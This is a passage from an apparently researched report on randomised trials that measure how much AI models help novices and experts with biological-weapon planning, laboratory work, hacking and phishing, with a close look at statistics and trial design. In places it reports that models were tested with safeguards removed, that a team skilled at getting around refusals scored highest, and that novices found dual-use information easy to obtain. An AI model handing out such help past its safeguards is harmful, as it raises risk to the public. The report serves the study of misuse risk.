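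If a model is updated mid-trial and only some participants in the AI arm get the new version, the arm no longer tests a single treatment. If the whole arm switches on the same day, the comparison between arms is still fair, but the result measures the effect of a service that changed during the trial. Hong and colleagues accepted this and gave the AI arm new models as they came out, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Their result reflects access to the best models available in the summer of 2025 and can't be separated into effects for each model.

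Interviewees wanted AI companies to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, which would keep the treatment stable. The result would still go out of date, because a trial takes months to recruit for, run and publish, and by then a better model is usually available. Rerunning the trial means finding new participants, whereas a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can be run on a new model straight away.

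### Refusals

Most public models refuse some dangerous requests, so a trial's result depends on whether the safeguards were on. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, so their trial was closer to a test of what the models could contribute if someone got past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards in place, so they tested what a novice could get from the models as companies offered them. Most of their participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

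The uplift a trial measures can depend on whether the model has safeguards. Suppose that in a trial with three arms, 20% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 22% with a safeguarded model and 35% with the same model without safeguards. The unsafeguarded model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 13 of them. A company that tested only the safeguarded version would report an uplift of 2 points. That would be correct until somebody found a reliable way around the safeguards, and then the relevant figure would be closer to 15. A company that tested only the unsafeguarded version would greatly overstate what its customers can do today.

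Gupta and colleagues are explicit about this, and caution that their pre-release results do not describe the model that Amazon deployed.

A safeguarded model may help freely with a harmless laboratory exercise but refuse the dangerous version of the same request. A trial that tests a safeguarded model only on harmless tasks could therefore overestimate how much help an attacker would get.

### Tasks

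A trial covers only some routes to harm, and may cover only part of each. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they gave participants the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. AI might help more with the omitted parts, or less. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of tasks that subject experts have judged realistic. Shared tasks would make trials easier to compare, but researchers might then settle on whatever is easiest to measure.

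Task difficulty matters as much as coverage. If a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, or so easy that almost everyone succeeds, the arms will have similar results whatever effect the AI has. Scoring intermediate steps helps, and Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task as well as a final criterion so they could detect progress among people who never finished.

Small choices about materials can also hide an effect. In one task set, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper on which the task was based, so the AI could not help by finding it. The two groups scored about the same.

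People who score highly with AI may have learned something or only copied its answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, unrelated to misuse, that separated the two. In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then all answered further questions about the problem without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse on these questions than the others. In a misuse trial, copied answers may be dangerous enough on their own, but a follow-up like this would also show whether the danger remains after a company bans the user.

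### Expectations and blinded scoring

Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have been given AI, because there is no chatbot equivalent of the dummy pill used in drug trials that they would mistake for the real thing. Those with AI may try harder because they expect to do well. Those without it may get discouraged, which makes the AI look more useful, or may work harder to show they can manage without it, which makes it look less useful.

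Researchers can reduce some of these effects. Cruces and colleagues paid participants based on their rank among others in the same arm with similar education, so those without AI had as good a chance of a prize as those with it. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers must also decide whether to treat expectations as a distortion. If a chatbot makes a would-be attacker confident enough to keep going, its encouragement may be part of the real effect, even if its technical advice is poor.

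Researchers can usually keep scorers from knowing which participants had AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two coordinators who had no part in the scoring collected the samples, which were labelled only with code names. Staff then assessed samples from both arms in mixed batches. Instruments took most of the measurements, which limited how much scorers' expectations about AI could affect the results.

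Written work is harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Even with names removed, an expert grading attack plans may recognise that style and mark a plan up for its polish or down because AI helped write it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends shuffling the work, using graders with no other role in the study, and checking how closely they agree, though graders who agree closely can still share a bias.

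### The pre-registered analysis

Before a trial starts, careful researchers publish their main outcome and their method of analysis. This pre-registration prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Suppose a team measures 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups, and the AI has no effect on any of them. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the team should expect two or three "significant" results among the 48 by chance.

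Analysis plans can change for good reasons. Hong and colleagues changed the statistical test when few participants succeeded, and they lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended. They made both changes before anyone doing the analysis knew which participants had been in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour a particular result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI. Most trials are small for such a strict threshold. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each arm and a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for a benefit, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. A two-sided test at 0.5% would have needed about 140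 people in each arm. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 30%, would require nearly 500 people in each arm at the stricter threshold. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants altogether.

The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but in a trial of a given size it also makes a real danger easier to miss. This is a drawback when the worry is misuse, because a safety team that reads "not significant" as "safe" would be worse off with the stricter threshold. The guidelines partly guard against this by having researchers report the effect size and its confidence interval, whatever the result of the significance test.

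### Assigned use and actual use

Some people in the AI arm will barely use the AI, and some in the control arm will use it anyway. The standard first step is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by their randomly assigned arm, regardless of whether they used the AI. This keeps the randomised groups intact and estimates the effect of offering people AI access.

Suppose that 30% of the AI arm succeed and 20% of the control arm, a difference of 10 percentage points. In the AI arm 80% of people use AI, and in the control arm 5% do. Assignment therefore changed AI use for only 75% of people. If it made no difference to anyone else, those 75% must account for the whole 10 points:

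effect on people whose use depended on assignment = 10 / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 13 points

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the complier average causal effect as a check on the intention-to-treat result, which should come first.

Comparing the people who used AI with those who didn't would be simpler, but it would bring the confounding back. The table shows one set of figures that would produce these results, with 100 people in each arm.

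| Participants | People in each arm | Successes in AI arm | Successes in control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI whatever their arm | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't use AI whatever their arm | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Use AI only if assigned to it | 75 | 26 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 |

The people in the control arm who use AI against the rules are the most capable, and the people in the AI arm who ignore it are the least capable. Across both arms, 32 of the 85 AI users succeed (38%) and 18 of the 115 non-users do (16%), which suggests an effect of 22 points. Removing everyone who didn't follow their assignment leaves 29 successes among 80 people in the AI arm and 17 among 95 in the control arm, a difference of 18 points. Both figures are too high because the groups being compared now differ in ability.

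The main analysis of Hong and colleagues' trial counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. AI's apparent benefit on one task was statistically significant only in a second analysis, which left these people out. That analysis excluded 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, but the two excluded groups may have been different kinds of people. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

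The 13-point estimate relies on its own assumptions. One is that assignment affects success only through AI use, which isn't true if being refused AI makes people give up. Another is that nobody does the reverse of what they are told, using AI only when assigned to go without it. The estimate also depends on how "use" is defined. If it means using AI for most of the work, people who asked a few useful questions count as non-users, and the calculation counts their gains as part of the effect on heavy users.

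The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence either. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 for the 10-point difference and from about −3 to 29 for the 13-point estimate.

A company deciding whether to offer a model to the public may care most about the effect of access. For an attacker who is certain to use the model, the effect of use is more relevant, although it still describes trial participants who followed their instructions.

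### Confounds, controls and remaining weaknesses

| Confound | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, motivation and other earlier differences | Random assignment, within skill levels in small trials | Chance can leave unmeasured traits uneven |
| Staff steering people into an arm | Independent, concealed assignment | Outsiders can check it only if researchers publish the procedure |
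| Training that only the AI arm receives | The same training for everyone before assignment | Short training doesn't produce practised users |
| AI use in the control arm | Blocked sites, monitoring and amnesties | Secret use, and AI-written web pages |
| Sharing between arms | Separate rooms or schedules | A problem in one room affects a whole arm |
| Model updates | A fixed version for the whole trial | Companies may not provide one, and the result soon dates |
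| Refusals | Separate arms with and without safeguards | Harmless tasks may trigger fewer refusals than real misuse |
| Participants' expectations | Equal rewards in both arms | Participants still know which arm they are in |
| Scorers' expectations | Blinded scoring and instrument readings | AI-assisted writing may be recognisable |
| Dropout and rule-breaking | Analysis by assigned arm | It understates the effect of actual use if AI helps |
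| Selective reporting | A pre-registered main outcome and analysis | Small trials can still miss real effects |

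## Trials of planning, knowledge and computer tasks

In most misuse trials, participants answer questions, write plans or solve programming problems, which costs less than laboratory work and avoids handling anything dangerous. Two early trials, published in 2024, found no statistically significant uplift. Later trials with stronger models have found large gains, although no participant has had to carry out a plan.

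### Two trials from 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 teams of three researchers play groups such as a doomsday cult and plan a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them judging the biology and half the practical operations. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

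viability = √(biology score × operations score)

This formula lowers the scores of lopsided plans, since good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work. One team with AI scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been about 2.9.

Plans averaged 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it. The p-value for this difference was 0.64, so if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with. No plan in either group was good enough to use, which partly supports this conclusion. But the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of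 about 0.8.

The make-up of a team seemed to matter far more than AI access. Three extra teams, all with AI, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, its plan had fewer graders and skipped a group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues examined the third team's chat logs, questioned its members, and concluded that the good biology came mostly from careful reading of academic papers. An investigator who had only found the plan next to the team's chat account might well have credited the AI.

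Refusals also weakened the test. One of the two models declined many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet and scored about the same as the internet-only teams. The other answered more readily, but it was slow, and its users had to spend time checking its answers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, which tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They answered one question about each of five stages in creating a biological threat, typically taking about three hours in total. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy out of 10. The average score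 was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students.

These differences were not significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For example, five outcomes on five tasks in two groups would make 50 tests and lower the threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, so the null result depends partly on the number of tests.

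The trial can't show whether experts gain more from AI than students do, because the two groups faced different safeguards. The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that the limitations of both trials made them more useful for designing later research than for settling the question.

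### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested much stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI could use several models on the same question and compare the answers, as a real attacker could. The ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many written questions to 13 hours for the longest programming task.

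The eight task sets covered subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments, handling human pathogens and programming simulated laboratory equipment. In three of the written sets, people had to pick out all the correct statements from a list. Such questions are hard to answer by guessing, since even six statements allow 64 selections. This helps explain why novices with only the internet did so badly.

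Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. People with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows four of the results.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 points |
| Handling human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 points |
| Programming task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61 points |
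| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 points |

The last row is the exception, and the difference there was not statistically significant. Participants received the key published paper for that task, so AI had less to add. Everyone in both groups scored zero on another of the programming tasks.

All the written answers came from the same ten people. Asking them many questions gives a good estimate of how AI affected those ten, but little information about how much uplift varies among novices.

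### Four times as accurate, or 12 points

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Yet 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The explanation seems to be that 4.16 is an odds ratio, since that is how the researchers label its interval. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

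An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and 17% means odds of 17 to 83, or 0.205. The ratio of the second to the first is 3.9, and rounding in the percentages could explain the difference from 4.16.

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but it can be much larger when success is common. A rise from 50% to 80% also has an odds ratio of 4, although the success rate is only 1.6 times as high.

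Even a correctly calculated ratio can make AI's effect seem larger than it was, because it omits the absolute scores. These novices were "more than three times as accurate" with AI, but they got only 12 more questions right out of every 100 and still got about 83 wrong. The choice of measure can also change which task looks most worrying. Virology troubleshooting has the largest ratio in the table but the smallest percentage-point gain of the three tasks on which AI helped.

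The absolute gain is usually more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. If 1,000 novices each tried one question, AI would add about 120 correct answers. If only three would-be attackers each made one attempt, the same gain would add less than one expected success.

When a project has several steps, AI could multiply the chance of success many times over while almost every attempt still fails. Suppose a novice must get three such questions right in a row, and that success on one doesn't affect success on the next. The chance of getting all three right would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, without AI and 0.17³, or about 1 in 200, with it. The ratio grows to 39, while the absolute gain shrinks to about half a percentage point. Both chances would be higher in practice, because real attackers could retry failed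 steps and someone who is good at one step is probably good at others.

### Against experts, and against the models alone

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

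These comparisons with experts were not part of the experiment, because nobody can be randomly assigned to be an expert. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The longer limit helped the novices being compared with experts, those with AI, whose scores rose over time on most task sets. Novices with only the internet hardly improved as they worked. Comparing the experts' answers with the best guesses that novices recorded after the first 30 minutes would have been fairer.

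The experts also had no AI, so the result shows only that a novice with AI can outscore a hurried expert without it. Testing whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts would require a group of experts who were allowed to use AI.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the novices' score. Novices often couldn't tell which of the models' answers to trust. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83% tried to check what they had been given. In one case, Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether water was suitable for a laboratory step, and the participant had to do further research. The models were better at the questions than the people checking them, and novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher.

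Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model with the average novice, who used a mixture of models. On the questions about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3% and the average model 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, which may have helped them.

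Trials of this kind can therefore understate what a model makes possible, because participants would often have done better by copying the best model's answers. Models have also improved since then. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scored 57.4% without human help on a version of the same virology test, about twice what the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored with 2025 models.

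### Planning trials at Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial of this kind for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic; OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was 18 months old by then. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the internet-only group. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

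Anthropic has since run trials with biologists who have PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. In the trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Protocols from the 12 people who used Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and Anthropic reports that they were significantly better than those from the six people who had only the internet. The total of 33 participants sometimes given for this trial also includes ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and five runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone.

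Secondary accounts also give overall scores, as a share of the available marks. One reports an average of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, which would be a 1.7-fold gain. Another reports 0.27 for the control group. The accounts might disagree because Anthropic's chart includes an earlier trial with its own control group. In that trial, 10 biologists used Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 had only the internet, and the reported gain was 1.97-fold. The counts of critical failures are firmer evidence than these scores because Anthropic gives them in its own text.

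Those counts also show how much results can vary in small trials. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but the newer model is unlikely to be less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to spend their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, one or two weak biologists could noticeably change the average.

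In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped. They found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The exercise had no comparison group, so the uplift ratings depended on the graders' opinions of what each biologist could have done alone. Such opinions can be unreliable. For example, several experts who tested the model directly agreed that it helped most in the areas they knew least, but one cautioned that they might just be worse at noticing its errors there.

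In published exercises for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI and asked each team to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the AI largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. That may be true, but every team had the AI, so the result would look the same if expertise in plant disease had mattered little for this task in the first place. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but this is again an opinion, since no team tried to do so.

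An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's biological risk depends mostly on exercises in which people probe it for weaknesses. Controlled trials may become rarer as models improve. Anthropic says it may skip them for models that don't advance the state of the art, and that it may spend less time establishing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This makes sense for a company deciding what to release, but the public may then know less about the uplift from the strongest models than about the uplift from models two years older.

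### Computer intrusion and phishing

Controlled trials with human participants are scarcer for computer intrusion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one in which Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. Everyone tried one hacking exercise with the internet alone and then a different exercise with the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift for either half. The exercise with Llama 3 always came second, as in the Amazon study's two-day comparison, so practice may have affected the scores. A difference in difficulty between the exercises could also have hidden an effect or created one.

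Much of the newer evidence concerns models working without a human user. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview can break into poorly secured systems, and it plans further tests against simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond. Tests without a human user matter more for cyber operations than for biology, because software can carry out an intrusion but not laboratory work. They don't measure how much a given attacker would gain over existing tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays a sceptical argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, someone who already had GPT-5.5 might gain little from Mythos Preview.

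In phishing, an attacker sends deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. It is easier to study because researchers can count the clicks. In 2024 Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers in four groups and published the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
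|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

AI-written emails made people 4.5 times as likely to click as generic emails did, a gain of 42 percentage points, but got the same click rate as emails written by human experts. The relevant comparison depends on the attacker. A criminal who had been sending the same clumsy message to everyone could get many more clicks by using AI. A well-funded group that already employs skilled writers would get no more clicks per message, but it could send tailored messages to far more people for the same money.

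The comparison with generic emails also mixes the effect of using AI with the effect of tailoring. The AI researched its targets and tailored its messages to them, while the generic emails were not tailored. Some of the 42 points must therefore come from tailoring, which people could do before AI. The apparent tie with human experts is imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, the data are compatible with AI being almost 30 points better or worse than the experts.

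### What a better plan is worth

A written plan is further from an attack than a click, which is an actual step in one. Scores for plans can rise a lot without anyone coming closer to success. In the Mythos Preview trial, a single critical failure was enough to ruin a protocol. The average fell to 4.3 critical failures, but no participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6, so the newer model did not increase the number of workable protocols.

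How much a flawed plan is worth depends on who holds it. An experienced virologist might spot two mistakes and correct them in an afternoon. A novice might not discover them until weeks of work had failed, and might not understand why even then. Anthropic observed this difference in its tests of Mythos 5.1, where users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors and others carried them forward. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial were also badly overconfident. Even when they said they were 100% sure of an answer they had reached with AI, they were right only about 45% of the time. (Without AI it was about 35%.)

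Planning trials can show whether AI gives people better access to knowledge than the internet does, and recent ones suggest it does. Better access matters most for someone who lacks only the knowledge. OpenAI found that step-by-step information about dangerous biology was already easy to find online in 2024, yet bioterrorism has been rare. It took this as a sign that the obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access and scientific expertise. If that is right, most would-be attackers would be unable to do the laboratory work even with a flawless plan.

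## Trials in a physical laboratory

Testing whether AI helps with laboratory work requires putting novices at a bench and seeing what they can make. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran such a trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. On the main measure, people with AI did no better than people with only the internet. Some readers concluded that people can't get laboratory skill from a chatbot, and others that the models of the time weren't good enough. The trial was too small to show which group was right, but researchers have since used its records to help explain where participants went wrong.

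### Eight weeks at the bench

Participants in the trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They were not typical of the public, though, as the 127 who took a reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with the usual average of 100.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The first of five tasks was learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings, called plasmids) and virus production (making a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself). The fifth task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

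The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Staff taught safety but not technique, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants in the AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers off. At the start these included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Models added during the trial were available for about two weeks at most, so the results mostly reflect models released in the first half of 2025. By late 2026 those models were several generations old.

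AI companies helped pay for the research. Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

### Four successes against five

The pre-registered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

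| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

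For the main outcome, the estimated ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are reasonably consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The trial was more informative about the absolute gain. Hong and colleagues designed it to detect a rise of about 22 percentage points in the success rate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 22 points is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models. But a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the rate, because it was low without AI.

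The low success rate is also why the trial had so little statistical power. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n comes to roughly 320 people per arm, or about 640 altogether. If 18.8% of the internet-only arm had succeeded, as Hong and colleagues expected, detecting a doubling would have taken only about 86 per arm.

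The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, according to the researchers' own calculation. One of them, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so a trial with 640 novices would cost less than four times as much, but finding that many with eight free weeks would be hard.

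### Signs of help

The clearest sign that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without. Success at each of the later tasks was a pre-specified secondary outcome. The one-sided p-value for cell culture was 0.059, just above the usual threshold, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. If the difference is real and the AI caused nobody to fail, the necessity formula implies that about a fifth of the AI arm's cell-culture successes would not have happened without the AI.

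Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, and the one-sided p-value fell to 0.025. There is little sign that excluding the others biased the comparison, since the published counts imply that two of the 13 people excluded from the AI arm had succeeded, as had two of the 12 excluded from the other arm.

The number of comparisons is a bigger reason for caution. Hong and colleagues tested four secondary outcomes in two sets of participants without adjusting the significance threshold, because they regarded each task as a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks alone would lower the threshold to 1.25%, and the result for regular attenders would no longer be significant.

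AI also seemed to save time. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting those who never succeeded as still working when the study ended. This analysis was exploratory, though it was planned before anyone knew who had been in which group. Six days might matter little to an attacker with no deadline, but seeing cells grow sooner might keep someone from giving up.

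Participants could start virus production only after making enough progress in cell culture. More people in the AI arm got that far, which may explain part of the gap between 18% and 12% in virus production. The gap is still a fair estimate of the overall effect of AI access, but it doesn't isolate how much the AI helped with virus production itself.

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm reached the step. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, a result this lopsided would be extremely unlikely. But anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few persistent people in one arm can put it ahead at many steps.

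A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. At 81%, there is still almost a one-in-five chance that it didn't help.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a single model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

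For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, while the raw counts give 0.79. The model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so better results on other tasks raise the estimate for the core sequence. This assumption is reasonable, but it strongly affects the estimate when the direct evidence is nine successes. If AI made a task harder, the model would also underestimate that effect.

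These later analyses suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none. But the researchers chose the pooled model after the main test had proved uninformative, so its result is more useful as a prediction for the next trial than as confirmation of an effect in this one.

### Heavy users and light users

Hong and colleagues compared people within the AI arm to see whether those who used AI more did better at cell culture, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). People with higher use had somewhat higher odds of success, with an odds ratio of 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use. The interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data can't show whether use and success were related.

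The comparison is not randomised, because participants were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how much to use it. More data would narrow the interval but would not fix this. Keen participants may have used AI more and also worked harder at the bench, which would make AI look more helpful than it was. Participants who were stuck may also have used it more, which would make it look less helpful.

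Suppose that an AI arm contains 40 able people and 40 who struggle, and that heavy use raises everyone's chance of success by 10 points. Able people succeed 75% of the time with light use and 85% with heavy use. The others succeed 45% and 55% of the time. If 30 of the strugglers but only 10 of the able people become heavy users, the results are:

| | Able people | Strugglers | Expected successes | Success rate |
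|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 30 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Light users | 30 | 10 | 27 | 67.5% |

Heavy users do 5 points worse, although heavy use helped each of them. Ability also mattered in the real trial, where scores on the reasoning test predicted success at cell culture.

Hong and colleagues' result is weak evidence for their claim that more AI use does not simply bring more success, because the interval is wide and confounding is likely. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices who deferred more to the AI scored higher. To measure the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by giving some people a daily limit on messages or extra training in how to ask questions.

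How people use the models may matter more than how much they use them. Two in five people in the AI arm never uploaded a picture, although the models could comment on photographs of cells or equipment.

### What participants believed

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants in the internet-only arm became more confident that AI would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it was helping. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

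Hong and colleagues attribute the AI users' disappointment to the models' limitations, because the two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Novices may also learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it. But the AI users did better at cell culture and succeeded at it sooner. People can't easily tell how they would have done without a tool they have used for weeks, or with one they were denied.

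This is a problem for any study that asks people how much AI helped. The participants who credited the model in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise made the same kind of judgement. A suspect may also be honestly mistaken when an investigator asks whether a chatbot made the difference.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

More than half of the internet-only arm succeeded at the cell-culture task without a mentor. This was surprising because, before the trial, many people thought the main obstacle for novices would be tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor.

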